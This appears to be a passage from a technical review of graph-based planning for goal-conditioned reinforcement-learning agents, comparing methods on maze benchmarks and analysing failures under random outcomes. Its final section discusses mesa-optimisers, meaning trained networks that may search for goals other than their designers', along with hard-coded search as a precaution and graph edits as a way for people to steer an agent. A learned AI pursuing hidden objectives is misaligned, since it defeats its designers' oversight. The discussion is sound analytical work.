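| Average | 11 | 49 | 1 | 45 | 55 | 64 |

DCRL raised the best average from 55% to 64%, with all of its gains in the maze and the puzzles. SHARSA still did much better on the cube tasks, even though they take fewer steps than the maze, so distance isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. Ordinary n-step updates did about as well as Transitive RL, but Park and colleagues note that n needs careful tuning for each task and Transitive RL has no such setting. Jeon and Lee give two figures for Transitive RL in the humanoid maze, 79% in the main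 comparison and 54% in a later one, so DCRL's lead there is somewhere between 14 and 39 points.

Transitive RL has another weakness, which Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, set out to repair. If no recording runs from s to g, its update never trains the value of that pair. GTRL adds a one-step target, which exists for any state and goal. It uses action values Q(s, a, g), which estimate the result of taking action a first. The targets are

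max{ Q(s, a, w) · Q(w, a_w, g), γ · Q(s′, a′, g) } if g comes later in the same recording,

γ · Q(s′, a′, g) otherwise,

where s′ is the next recorded state, and a_w and a′ are the actions recorded at w and s′. When s or s′ is already the goal, the target is simply 1 or γ.

GTRL averaged 35.2% success on five stitch tasks, compared with 9.8% for Transitive RL and 24.8% for QRL. On ten standard tasks, it averaged 72.7%, compared with 55.2% for Transitive RL. When Chowdhury and colleagues went back to using only goals from the same recording, success fell by up to 60.6 percentage points.

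The drawback of this improvement is deeper bootstrapping, because pairs from different recordings depend on one-step updates again. This may be why QRL still leads on *pointmaze-large-stitch*, where it reached 84% and no other method, including GTRL, got above 34%.

| Method | Bootstrap depth for H steps within a recording | How it joins different recordings |
|---|---|---|
| One-step updates | H − 1 | One-step updates |
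| n-step updates | About H/n | n-step updates |
| Transitive RL | Proportional to log H on average, to H at worst | No direct training |
| DCRL | About log₂(H/n) | n-step updates, depth about H/n |
| GTRL | Proportional to log H at best | One-step updates, depth about H |

These experiments measure success rather than planning invariance. A direct test would add a planner to the trained policies and check whether they improve, as Opryshko and colleagues did with QRL.

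### Training the policy to replace the planner

A policy can also learn planning invariance directly, if its training penalises any difference between its action for the final goal and its action for a subgoal on the way. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) describes three methods that do this. In RIS (2021), a second network proposes a subgoal about halfway to the goal. PIG (Kim and colleagues, 2023) imitates a graph planner by penalising the squared difference between the two actions. SAW (2025) works offline and takes its subgoals from recorded data, giving more weight to those that help the agent reach the final goal. Once trained, the policies act without a planner or subgoals.

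Opryshko and colleagues tested SAW with and without search, which shows how well it learned to act without a planner. The success rates below are all for the ant.

| Dataset | SAW alone (%) | SAW with search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| antmaze-medium-navigate | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| antmaze-large-navigate | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| antmaze-giant-navigate | 68.5 | 71.0 |
| antmaze-medium-stitch | 64.0 | 94.0 |
| antmaze-large-stitch | 3.1 | 86.2 |
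| antmaze-giant-stitch | 0.0 | 36.8 |

SAW's policy did almost as well alone as with a planner when the recordings contained long journeys, but when they contained only short trips, as in the stitch data, it failed in the larger mazes without search. This is probably because SAW samples its subgoals from recorded trajectories, and no single trajectory in the stitch data covers the whole route. TTGS can combine trajectories into a path that SAW never had as an example.

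The kind of data isn't the only factor, though, because search also nearly doubled SAW's success on *humanoidmaze-giant-navigate*, where the recordings contain long journeys.

Copying the action for a subgoal can also be a mistake, because subgoals often specify only a position. A walking robot might reach that position by falling forward and then be unable to continue. Serris and colleagues compared several ways of training with the same hand-written planner in five simulated environments. RIS's penalty worked well in three of them but poorly with a hopping robot and a walking robot, which have to reach each subgoal in a state from which they can continue.

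Their own method, LG-AC, rewards the policy for reaching every goal in the plan. The policy receives only the final goal g and learns to choose actions that maximise

Σ Q(s, r, g, a), summed over all goals r in the plan,

where Q(s, r, g, a) estimates the agent's chance of passing through r, discounted for delay, if it takes action a and then keeps heading for g. An action that reaches the next subgoal but ruins the rest of the trip gets a low total. LG-AC had the best average performance across the five environments.

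A policy may become less dependent on a planner without such a penalty. Myers and colleagues cite an earlier method, C-Planning, that uses a planner to gather training data. After training, the policy succeeded about as often without the planner as with it.

The largest savings in computation come from replacing a search over individual actions. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, do this for LeWorldModel, the world model that Graph Anchors also uses. Its standard planner tries 9,000 action sequences for each plan, which takes 45,000 predictions. The replacement is a small network f that takes the code of the current image, the code of the goal image and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. It learns by minimising

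‖f(z_t, z_(t+h), h) − a_t‖²,

where z_t and z_(t+h) are the codes of two images recorded h steps apart and a_t is the recorded action. The network therefore imitates the actions in the recordings, and never sees a plan that the search produced.

| Task | Network (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 100 | 84 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 84 | 83 |
| Moving a cube | 99 | 67 |
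| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 100 | 70 |

The network made each decision 100 to 130 times faster. Whole episodes ran only about 8 times faster for the arm and 33 to 38 times faster for the block and the two rooms, because simulating the environment also takes time. In a second set of tests with fewer episodes, the network did better on three of the four tasks and worse on the block task, where it scored 85% against 89%.

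An earlier version by Nguyen and colleagues shows why the goal has to be an input. Their network learned to identify the action between two consecutive images almost perfectly. To plan, they drew a straight line from the current code to the goal's code and used the network to infer the actions that would move along it. This worked poorly, probably because points on the line don't necessarily correspond to states the agent can pass through.

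The standard search is also a fairly weak baseline at long range, because the distance between codes is a poor guide to distant goals. The network's tests had a limit of 50 steps, far fewer than the giant OGBench mazes require.

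## What goes wrong when actions have random outcomes?

A planner that adds up short distances assumes the agent will complete every leg of the route. This is close to true in most mazes, because a competent policy usually reaches a waypoint a few steps away and can try again if it misses. The assumption fails when a leg depends on chance and the agent can't undo a bad outcome.

Suppose a teleporter stands one step from the start. It sends the agent to a spot 19 steps from the goal one time in three, and otherwise to a room with no exit. A safe route takes 80 steps, and the policy completes it 98% of the time. The dataset contains many trips through the teleporter, including some that come out near the goal, so a graph built from this data contains a 20-step path through the teleporter and an 80-step path around it. A shortest-path search picks the 20-step path, and the agent fails two times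 out of three.

Bae and colleagues call this a *path mirage*. The usual protections against false shortcuts don't prevent it. A cap on edge length doesn't remove the jump, which takes only one step. The value networks in an ensemble may give it similar estimates, because the data cover it well. Even allowing only recorded moves keeps it, since the recorded agent did make the jump. An agent that could practise would probably discover the problem, but an offline agent can't.

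### Three quantities to minimise

A planner could minimise the length of the shortest recorded path, the expected time to arrive or the probability of failure. The table compares these objectives for the two routes, along with two compromises between time and risk.

| Quantity | Teleporter | Safe route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest recorded path | 20 steps | 80 steps | Teleporter |
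| Expected time to arrive | Infinite | Infinite | Neither |
| Expected steps, with a 500-step penalty for failure | 341 | 90 | Safe route |
| Discounted value (γ = 0.99) | 0.27 | 0.44 | Safe route |
| Probability of failure | 67% | 2% | Safe route |

The expected time is infinite for both routes because an agent that fails never arrives, and even a 2% chance of failure makes the average infinite. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) describes two ways to avoid this problem.

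One way to plan when failure is possible is to give it a finite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues use the example of a traveller who might miss a concert by taking a cheap flight with a connection, but would lose only the price of the ticket. In the teleporter example, the safe route becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds about 112 steps. When failure may be fatal, as in climbing Everest, the planner can instead minimise the probability of failure first, and use expected cost only to choose among the safest plans. Kolobov and colleagues show that the two approaches agree if the penalty is high enough.

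Discounting also imposes a limited penalty for failure, but the penalty may be too small. If the safe route were longer than about 127 steps, the teleporter would have the higher discounted value, despite failing two-thirds of the time. Ant routes in OGBench can take about 1,000 steps, so an agent might choose the teleporter even if its discounted values, or the successor distances derived from them, were exactly correct.

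### Why learned values favour lucky routes

In practice, learned values are often more optimistic than this. HIQL's loss gives extra weight to better-than-expected outcomes, so it can lead to overvaluing actions that only turn out well by luck. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a lucky trip through the teleporter is worth about −18 and an unlucky one −100. The average is −73, worse than the safe route's −56. Training with HIQL's loss at τ = 0.9 would instead give the teleporter a value of about −33 and the safe route about −55.

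*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) describes this problem and a remedy. A separate action-value function learns the average over next states, and only the comparison between actions uses the optimistic loss. GCIQL keeps this separation, but HIQL drops it so that its value function can learn from recordings without actions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that dropping it may overestimate values by "implicitly assuming that all noise is controllable".

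Hindsight relabelling adds another bias. Only the lucky third of trips through the teleporter can later pass through the goal. If training goals come from later in the same recording, every teleporter trip labelled with this goal is a success. GTRL corrects for this by multiplying each such example's weight by

(average value over the action's possible outcomes) / (value of the outcome that occurred).

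For the lucky trips, this ratio is 1/3. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues keep the ratio between 1/2 and 2, so they would correct only part of the bias.

They also prove that more data doesn't solve the problem. If an update only joins recorded transitions, its estimates converge to the length of the luckiest path. In their example, an action leads with equal probability either to a state one step from the goal or to a 10-step corridor. The update estimates a distance of 2 steps, while the correct discounted value corresponds to 6.4 steps. The error comes from treating a recorded transition as an outcome the agent can choose. Joining two correct values can't cause an overestimate, because the triangle inequality holds for random outcomes too.

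OGBench's teleport maze, where one of the three random exits is a dead end, tests how much this matters. The table compares the ant's success rates (%) in this maze and the large maze, which is the same size. GCIVL is a flat policy that uses the same kind of value function as HIQL.

| Method | Large, navigate | Teleport, navigate | Large, stitch | Teleport, stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 16 | 39 | 18 | 39 |
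| GCIQL | 34 | 35 | 7 | 17 |
| QRL | 75 | 35 | 18 | 24 |
| Contrastive RL | 83 | 53 | 11 | 31 |
| HIQL | 91 | 42 | 67 | 36 |

Park and colleagues conclude that HIQL and QRL overestimate how well actions with random outcomes will turn out, while contrastive RL is more robust, probably because it learns from complete recorded futures. Still, contrastive RL lost 30 points on the navigate data. QRL did worst with the point agent, falling from 86% in the large maze to 4% in the teleport maze.

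Some weak policies did better with teleporters than without them. A policy that can't cross the maze may still reach a distant goal if it enters a teleporter and gets lucky, so a success rate of 30 to 40% is poor evidence that a method handles randomness well.

Methods designed to average over outcomes have improved these results only moderately. In tests where the goal specified only the relevant coordinates, GTRL averaged 42% across four teleport datasets, compared with 33% for Transitive RL and 38% for GCIVL. Temporal metric distillation (TMD) learns distances that are, in theory, correct when outcomes are random. In experiments by Myers and colleagues, it reached 50% with the ant on the explore data but only 29% with the point on the stitch data.

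### Planning around branches

*Branch-aware Graph Planning* (BGP), Bae and colleagues' method, uses the graph to handle random outcomes instead of relying on the value function to average over them correctly. It has five steps.

1. **Score the uncertainty of each state.** A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learns to predict the next five actions and states as normal distributions. A state's score is the discounted sum of the entropies of these predictions, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The score is high near a teleporter, but also at a junction where the recorded agent went different ways.
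2. **Choose landmarks.** The method takes the most uncertain states, often just the top 1% in teleport mazes, and groups them into 50 to 200 clusters. The recorded state nearest to each cluster's centre becomes a landmark. Every other state in the data joins its nearest cluster.
3. **Build a first graph to measure distances.** Its edge lengths come from HIQL's value function. The distance d(s, g) is the length of the shortest path in this graph, or infinity if there is no path. Long distances are therefore sums of short-range estimates.
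4. **Build a second graph for the current goal.** The cost of an edge depends on where the agent might end up after reaching the next landmark, and how far each of those places is from the goal.
5. **Find the cheapest path in the second graph.** HIQL's policy then pursues the landmarks on this path one after another.

The printed formula for the edge cost in step 4 is

e_g(v_i, v_j) = E[max(0, d(s_k, g) − d(s_i, g))],

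where s_i is a state in the cluster of landmark v_i, and s_k is a state in one of the clusters that recorded trajectories reach from the cluster of v_j. In the teleporter example, some of these states are in the closed room, where d(s_k, g) is infinite. The average is then infinite too, so the planner removes the edge and takes the safe route.

The formula doesn't match the description around it. The maximum prevents the cost from being negative, but Bae and colleagues write that edges leading towards the goal have negative costs. They add a constant to every edge to make the costs suitable for Dijkstra's algorithm. This can change which path has the lowest total cost, because it adds more to paths with more edges. For example, three edges of −5 have a lower total than two edges of −6, but after adding 6 to each edge, the totals are 3 and 0, so the two-edge path has the lower total. Dead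 ends have an infinite cost in either version.

The infinite cost also makes the planner remove any edge with a possible outcome from which the goal is unreachable, whether that outcome's probability is 67% or 1%. If every route carried a small risk, the planner might find no path, while Kolobov and colleagues' safest-first rule would still pick the least risky route.

BGP also changes how the policy trains. It cuts each recording wherever the agent moves from one cluster to another, and joins three consecutive pieces into a training window. Each transition and its goal come from the same window. The policy only has to move the agent between nearby landmarks, so it doesn't need values for distant goals, which would depend on many random events.

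### How well it works

The table shows success rates in per cent on the teleport mazes. The figures for HIQL, QRL and contrastive RL are from OGBench, and the rest are from Bae and colleagues.

| Dataset | HIQL | QRL | Contrastive RL | TMD | Graph-Assisted Stitching | BGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-teleport-navigate | 42 | 35 | 53 | 27 | 39 | 90 |
| antmaze-teleport-stitch | 36 | 24 | 31 | 29 | 39 | 92 |
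| antmaze-teleport-explore | 34 | 2 | 20 | 50 | 32 | 93 |
| pointmaze-teleport-navigate | 18 | 4 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 99 |
| pointmaze-teleport-stitch | 34 | 9 | 4 | 29 | 6 | 98 |

The three ant scores for Graph-Assisted Stitching are identical to OGBench's scores for GCIVL, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying mistake. Bae and colleagues' figures for QRL and contrastive RL also differ from OGBench's on some of these datasets. But no other method in either set of results exceeded 53% on any of the ant's teleport datasets, so BGP's lead doesn't depend on these discrepancies.

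In the large maze, which has no teleporters, BGP reached 90% with the ant on the navigate data, about the same as HIQL (91%) and Graph-Assisted Stitching (93%), so its large advantage in the teleport maze probably comes from how it handles randomness. Bae and colleagues tested this more directly by changing one part of the method at a time and averaging the ant's results on the navigate and stitch data.

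| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91.2 |
| Uncertainty predicted one step ahead instead of five | 86.7 |
| Training on whole recordings | 84.4 |
| Random landmarks | 69.4 |
| Distances taken directly from the value function | 46.8 |
| Ordinary edge costs | 44.3 |

With ordinary edge costs, the planner often sent the agent through a teleporter, and these routes succeeded about a third of the time. Taking distances directly from the value function was almost as harmful. One likely reason is that discounting gives an unreachable goal almost the same value as a distant one, whereas the first graph gives an unreachable goal an infinite distance.

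Bae and colleagues also varied the number of active teleporters from zero to four. For each number, they collected new data with a controller that followed shortest routes and ignored the teleporters. On the navigate data, HIQL's success rate fell sharply as they added teleporters, while BGP's hardly changed. On the stitch data, HIQL failed without teleporters and succeeded about 33% of the time with them, apparently by luck. BGP still succeeded about 90% of the time with four teleporters, roughly 10 percentage points more than a version trained on whole recordings.

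These results use the best settings found for each dataset, and finding them requires testing policies in the maze. On *antmaze-teleport-navigate*, Bae and colleagues simulated a search over 60 combinations of settings. The expected success rate was 65% after one test episode (95% interval 12% to 88%), 80% after 35 and 84% after 200. Teleporters are also an unusually simple kind of randomness because they affect only a few places in the maze.

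### Why the costs depend on the goal

SoRB and TTGS can compute their edge costs once and reuse them for every goal. BGP can reuse its first graph but not its second, because whether an outcome is a failure depends on the goal.

Suppose the new goal is inside the closed room. The teleporter is the only way in, and it works two times out of three. If it sends the agent to the other exit, the agent can walk back and try again. No outcome makes the goal unreachable, so the planner must keep the edge that it had to remove for the first goal.

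A planner can account for some risks even when its score for each leg doesn't depend on the final goal. Divide-and-conquer tree search does this by scoring a plan as the product of the policy's chances of success on each leg. In the original example, the jump to the useful exit has a one-in-three chance, so this rule would correctly prefer the safe route. But suppose all three exits of a teleporter are close to the goal. The agent would almost always reach the goal, yet a plan through any particular exit scores at most one in three, because that is the chance of reaching that exit.

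To handle both cases, the planner has to consider every possible outcome of an edge and how far each outcome is from the current goal. It can store the list of outcomes once, but must recalculate the edge weights for each new goal. BGP has at most 200 landmarks, or about 40,000 ordered pairs, so recalculating them is manageable. Recalculating TTGS's 16 million pairs for every goal would take far longer.

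## Does adding search give a clearer case of general-purpose retargetable search?

A planner on top of a goal-conditioned policy is a clearer case of search than the policy alone, because anyone can list the routes it compares and the learned distances it uses to choose between them. It is only slightly more general than the policy, since both take the same kind of goal. It isn't evidence that training produces search, because programmers wrote the planner. How much each point matters depends on what counts as search, which researchers disagree about.

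### What counts as search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that internally searches through candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on the effects of its behaviour. A planning algorithm qualifies, but a bottle cap doesn't, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. The paper is mainly concerned with *mesa-optimisers*, which are trained networks that are themselves optimisers. Such a network might search for something other than what its designers trained it to achieve.

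*What's General-Purpose Search*, a forum post by johnswentworth (2022), defines general-purpose search more broadly, as any process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The process is retargetable because someone can give it a different goal. The definition covers only planning, not gathering information, building a model of the world or carrying out the plan.

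In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut objects that this includes too much. The formula for the best-fitting line through any set of data points takes a problem and returns the solution without evaluating any other line. Sourbut reserves "search" for processes that evaluate proposals. One proposal can be enough, as long as the process could have rejected it.

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) doubt that anyone has a good definition of search yet. Familiar search algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them and use the results to narrow the options. But people often search over constraints or subproblems instead, so a test for complete candidate solutions could miss a real search. They do expect general-purpose search to be recognisable by taking its target as an input rather than having it built into the process.

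Another forum commenter, nostalgebraist, makes a related point in a discussion titled *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. If an optimiser doesn't have to adapt when its objective changes, then every program is an optimiser, because whatever a program does maximises some function.

### Applying the definitions to a policy alone

A goal-conditioned policy easily meets nostalgebraist's condition, because changing the goal input changes its behaviour. Whether the policy searches is less clear, and depends partly on how it picks an action.

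For robots with continuous movements, the policy is usually a network that outputs the action directly. It isn't designed to generate or compare alternatives, so in Sourbut's terms it resembles the line-fitting formula. Its weights might still implement a search that nobody designed, but reaching goals doesn't show that they do.

The policy that Eysenbach and colleagues used in simulated houses is a borderline case. It scores each of the four moves with the value network and takes the best. The definition by Hubinger and colleagues, read literally, covers this policy because it searches four outputs using an explicit score. Kaelbling's 1993 algorithm does the same with scores stored in a table. But Hubinger and colleagues also hold that a model that learns a table with a separate answer for every input cannot be a mesa-optimiser.

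One way to understand this is to ask when the optimisation happened. NicholasKees and janus count picking one of 2^N candidates as N bits of optimisation and suggest asking where those bits come from. Picking one of four moves counts as 2 bits, so 100 such choices count as 200. But each choice is trivial once the scores are right, and training produced the scores.

The policy doesn't clearly fit johnswentworth's definition either, because it returns an action rather than a plan. For a fixed goal, the policy does specify what to do in every state, which could be called a plan, but then a sufficiently large lookup table would also count as general-purpose search.

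### Locating the search in the planner

In a graph planner, every element that the definitions mention has a definite place in the program.

| Element | In SoRB and TTGS |
|---|---|
| Search space | Paths through stored states |
| Objective | Lowest total edge cost from the start to the goal |
| Target | The goal state, added to the graph (SoRB) or matched to the nearest stored state (TTGS) |
| Returned plan | An ordered list of waypoints |

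This meets the criteria set by Hubinger and colleagues, johnswentworth and Sourbut. Dijkstra's algorithm weighs proposals by comparing each new way of reaching a node with the best one so far, although it doesn't generate complete routes and score them one by one. johnswentworth describes A* similarly, as a method that solves many small routing problems on the way to solving a large one.

The graph also makes the search space much smaller. A humanoid with 21 joints that walks for 3,000 steps needs about 63,000 joint commands. The planner only has to choose a sequence of stored states, and the policy fills in the movements between them. A sequence of ten waypoints chosen from 4,000 states takes about 120 bits to specify. NicholasKees and janus give a similar example from chess, where masters remember common groups of pieces as single units.

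### Waypoints as smaller versions of the problem

According to johnswentworth, retargetable search is useful partly because it can call itself. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same method with a different destination.

Goal-conditioned planners fit this description well. A waypoint w is a state, just like the final goal g, so the planner can pass w to the same policy, written π(a | s, w), and doesn't need a separately trained skill for reaching waypoints. Divide-and-conquer tree search goes further and applies its whole search procedure to each half of a task. In SoRB, the recursion stops after one level because the policy handles each short trip without searching again.

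johnswentworth also argues that useful heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not on the exact goal. Someone with little free time might begin planning any errand by looking for a gap in the calendar. Learned distances between stored states are reusable in a similar way, because they depend on the layout of the maze and not on today's destination. Opryshko and colleagues call their graph "goal-agnostic" for this reason. A new start and goal need only about 8,000 further distance predictions, to find the nearest stored states.

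The match isn't perfect, however. A heuristic for A*, such as the straight-line distance to a maze's exit, only guides the order of the search, so a bad guess usually just slows it down. TTGS uses the predicted distances as edge costs, so a wrong prediction can send the agent into a wall. And when actions have random outcomes, the right edge costs may depend on the goal.

SoRB also stores a table of shortest-path lengths between all its nodes. johnswentworth treats stored solutions as a way to speed up a search, not to steer it. With 1,000 nodes, SoRB still compares up to a million combinations of first and last waypoints for each decision. But if the possible starts and goals were fixed, it could store the best first waypoint for every pair and follow the same routes without comparing anything at run time. So we can't tell from a system's behaviour how much of the search took place in advance.

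### Deleting a node

The planner also gives people a way to change the route without changing the goal. Take the earlier example, in which the shortest route from S to G runs through A, B and C, and add a detour through two more stored states, D and E. With a cap of 10 steps, the graph contains these edges:

S → A (8), A → B (9), B → C (7), C → G (8), A → D (9), D → E (9), E → C (6).

Suppose the robot should avoid the corridor that contains B, perhaps because the floor is wet. Someone can delete B or increase the weight of the edge that leads to it.

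| Change to the graph | Planned route | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | S → A → B → C → G | 32 |
| Delete B | S → A → D → E → C → G | 40 |
| Raise the cost of A → B from 9 to 20 | S → A → D → E → C → G | 40 |
| Delete B and D | None | – |

After the deletion, Dijkstra's running totals are 8 at A, 17 at D, 26 at E, 32 at C and 40 at G. With the higher cost, the old route is still available but totals 43, so the search picks the detour. Any cost above 17 for A → B would have the same effect. In both cases, the policy receives D instead of B at A, and no network weights change.

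The policy alone has no equivalent, because its only inputs are the current state and G. Keeping it out of the corridor would mean retraining it or editing its weights. NicholasKees and janus explain why such edits are difficult. Researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to detect a concept inside a chess network, such as king safety. But the probe may instead be detecting something correlated with that concept, such as the number of pieces on the board. Even if the probe detects the right concept, it may be impossible to change that concept without disturbing many others.

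Several experiments have changed plans by altering only the graph. For example, Emmons and colleagues deleted failed edges, and Eysenbach and colleagues moved their agent to unseen houses. When Opryshko and colleagues lowered the threshold above which edges are heavily penalized, the planner gave the same policy less direct routes with more waypoints.

But removing B from the plan doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay out of the corridor. A real graph probably contains other states close to B, and the new route will go through one of them. Closing the corridor requires deleting every node in it and every edge that crosses it. If no path remains, as in the last row of the table, SoRB sends the policy straight towards G, quite possibly through the corridor.

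TTGS has a less obvious problem. It gives the policy the farthest waypoint on the path that the value function predicts is within T steps. Suppose T is 20 and the robot is at A. C is on the new path, and the value function still predicts that C is 16 steps away, because the deletion didn't change the value function. TTGS therefore skips D and E and gives the policy C as its goal. The quickest way to C is through B, so the robot still walks down the wet corridor even though the plan has changed.

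Measuring the distance to each waypoint along the edited path could fix this. C would then be 24 steps from A and out of range, so the policy would receive E, which is 18 steps away through D. The TTGS experiments didn't test this kind of edit.

### What the planner leaves unchanged

The planner accepts a huge number of goals, but they are all of the form "be in this state". A graph of maze positions covers a far narrower range of goals than johnswentworth's motivating example, in which a colleague built a prototype of an office, dealt with neighbours' complaints about a party and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas.

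The goals also have to resemble states in the data. Opryshko and colleagues give this as the reason search barely helped in the robot-arm tasks. The planner accepts an unfamiliar goal as an input but may not find a useful route to it.

A graph still allows a few kinds of goal that the policy has no input for. The planner can find the closest of three exits by running Dijkstra's algorithm until it has found the shortest route to one of them. It can plan a visit to one place before another by joining two routes, and it can avoid a place, with the precautions described above. Zhu and colleagues' kitchen robot took on newly rewarded skills after the planner recalculated the values of the graph's nodes. These extensions are modest because someone still has to express each goal in terms of states, routes or edge costs.

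How much this matters depends on what counts as a "fairly broad range" of goals, and johnswentworth sets no threshold. But the post gives path-finding between any two points of a graph as an example of retargetable search. By that standard the planner qualifies, although it isn't a general problem solver.

Adding search leaves the networks as hard to interpret as before. If the planner sends the agent along a false shortcut from A to C, anyone can see that it did so because the predicted distance was 3 steps, but it is hard to tell why the network predicted 3. It is also hard to tell why the policy makes the joint movements it does between waypoints.

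This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to understand the whole agent, but the planner is still doing search. It compares routes even when the learned distances are wrong, and under johnswentworth's definition, neither the distances nor the goal-conditioned policy is part of the search.

### Designed search and learned search

Hubinger and colleagues discuss TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent much like these planners, which searches a tree of predicted future states as part of calculating its action values. They call it an optimiser "by design" because its programmers built the tree search into the network. If an ordinary network learned to do the same search, they would call it a mesa-optimiser. SoRB and TTGS are also optimisers by design, so their success can't show that an ordinary network would learn to search.

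It does show that search is useful in these tasks, which bears on whether training might favour it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, and the environment contains N situations that each need a completely different policy. Training can either prepare an answer for every situation or spend f(x) bits on producing a network that does x bits of search at run time. The optimisation available in each situation is then

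(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose each bit of run-time search takes 50 bits away from training, so f(x) = 50x. With 10 situations, each bit of search lowers the total for each situation by 4 bits, because it removes 5 bits of preparation and adds only 1 bit of search. With 1,000 situations, it raises that total by 0.95 bits. Search raises the total when there are more than 50 situations.

A maze with 1,000 places has about a million pairs of starts and goals, but one good distance function can cover them all because the routes share most of their corridors. The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common, so the number of pairs seems to favour search more strongly than it should.

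An explicit planner also reduces the need for a network to learn search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest hard-coding the optimisation as a possible precaution, so that the learned part supplies only the objective. TTGS comes close to this. The network supplies distances and short movements, and Dijkstra's algorithm does the search. But the policy network could still contain a learned search of its own.

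The network's architecture limits what such a search could look like. NicholasKees and janus point out that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and information moves through them in one direction. This limits the number of sequential steps in a single prediction, and the network has to learn a routine again in every layer that uses it. The same reasoning applies to any policy network without loops. Dijkstra's algorithm on thousands of nodes wouldn't fit, although a more parallel method might.

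*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies learned search directly. It gives transformer weights that carry out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up to try another. It also proves that reinforcement learning can produce this ability, at least in its simplified setting.

*TACIT* (2026) points the other way. It describes a transformer that draws solutions to mazes in a series of steps. In all 20 mazes tested, the beginning, middle and end of the path appeared at the same step. The paper takes this as decisive evidence that the network doesn't build the path piece by piece from the entrance. That conclusion is too strong. Dijkstra's algorithm explores outwards from the start, but it would produce the same result because it can't output any of the path until it has reached the goal. The result does show that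 a network can solve a maze without visibly searching it.

### Systems that behave the same

A planning-invariant policy may act exactly as it would with a planner. Myers and colleagues point out that an optimal policy is always planning-invariant with respect to an optimal planner. It could therefore be impossible to tell a perfect policy from a perfect planner by watching them reach goals.

This is a problem for anyone who defines search by behaviour, but not for Hubinger and colleagues, who define it by the algorithm. The two systems also respond differently to changes. If someone deletes B from the planner's graph and the planner follows the edited path, its agent takes the detour. The policy alone has no graph to edit, so it keeps using the corridor.

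Such a test can confirm that the planner searches, but it can't rule out a search inside the policy, because researchers would have to find a learned search before they could edit it. Equal success rates with and without a planner are even weaker evidence, because two agents can succeed equally often while taking different routes.

The answer also depends on what counts as the system. Eysenbach and colleagues treat the policy and the graph search together as a new policy, SearchPolicy, which takes a state and a goal and returns an action, just as the original policy does. The search is part of the system if the system includes everything that helps choose the action, but if the system is only the network, adding a planner doesn't change it.

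The wider boundary seems more natural for these agents. Hubinger and colleagues draw the boundary this widely for programs that play Go and chess, which combine learned networks with a hand-coded tree search. The stored states also belong inside the boundary, because neither SoRB nor TTGS can plan without them.

Programmers can also put the planner inside the network. A *value iteration network* contains layers designed to imitate a standard planning calculation, and their weights are learned together with the rest of the policy. In the house experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues, its success rate fell quickly as goals became more distant, so a built-in planner doesn't guarantee good plans.

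Methods that predict subgoals are another intermediate case. The subgoal from HIQL's upper network could count as a very short plan, but the network fails Sourbut's test because it makes only one proposal and has no step that could reject it.

A small change would turn the method into a search without retraining any network. The upper network could propose 20 subgoals, and the value function could score each one by the predicted distance from the current state to the subgoal and from the subgoal to the goal. The agent would then pursue the subgoal with the best score. These subgoals might not be any better, because the value function's errors at long range would also affect the scores.

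### Search with known actions

Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) study a different, more general kind of planner in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*. Each problem comes with a complete written description of the objects, the relations between them and the effects of each action. In Blocksworld, for example, the agent rearranges towers of blocks. A goal is a list of relations, such as block 1 being on block 2, and many states may satisfy it.

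Their method, GSP, trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), which is minus the number of steps needed to reach the goal if the agent takes action a in state s. The search repeatedly expands the state and action with the highest value of

g(s) + 2Q(s, a),

where g(s) is minus the number of steps taken so far. This is a version of A* that gives extra weight to the estimated distance remaining. Each search provides new training data, and the improved network guides the next search.

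The network represents a problem as a set of objects and relations, so it can handle any number of objects. After training on problems with at most 29 blocks, it solved problems with up to 488. A goal-conditioned policy for a maze can take new goals, but it has no comparable way to handle a robot with extra legs or a table with 400 more cubes.

GSP can also run without search, by always taking the action with the highest Q. The table compares the percentage of test problems that the same kind of trained network solves with and without search.

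| Problem | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100 | 79 |
| Spanner | 100 | 27 |
| Transport | 73 | 57 |
| Floortile | 20 | 28 |
| Sokoban, up to 99 × 99 squares | 14 | 32 |
| Sokoban, 10 × 10 squares | 68 | 100 |
| The Witness | 67 | 100 |
| PushWorld, basic level | 47 | 100 |

Search solved every problem in the last three rows but made results worse in the first three. This is partly because the search could expand at most 10,000 nodes in the first five rows, compared with 100,000 in the last three, and the largest problems in those five rows have an enormous number of possible actions.

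Aichmüller and colleagues also find that, on unfamiliar problems, the network is better at ranking the actions available in one state than at comparing states from different parts of the search. The ranking is enough to choose the next action, but A* also has to compare states across the search. Goal-conditioned value functions often have the opposite weakness. They can be good enough for planning a route but rank actions poorly when the goal is far away.

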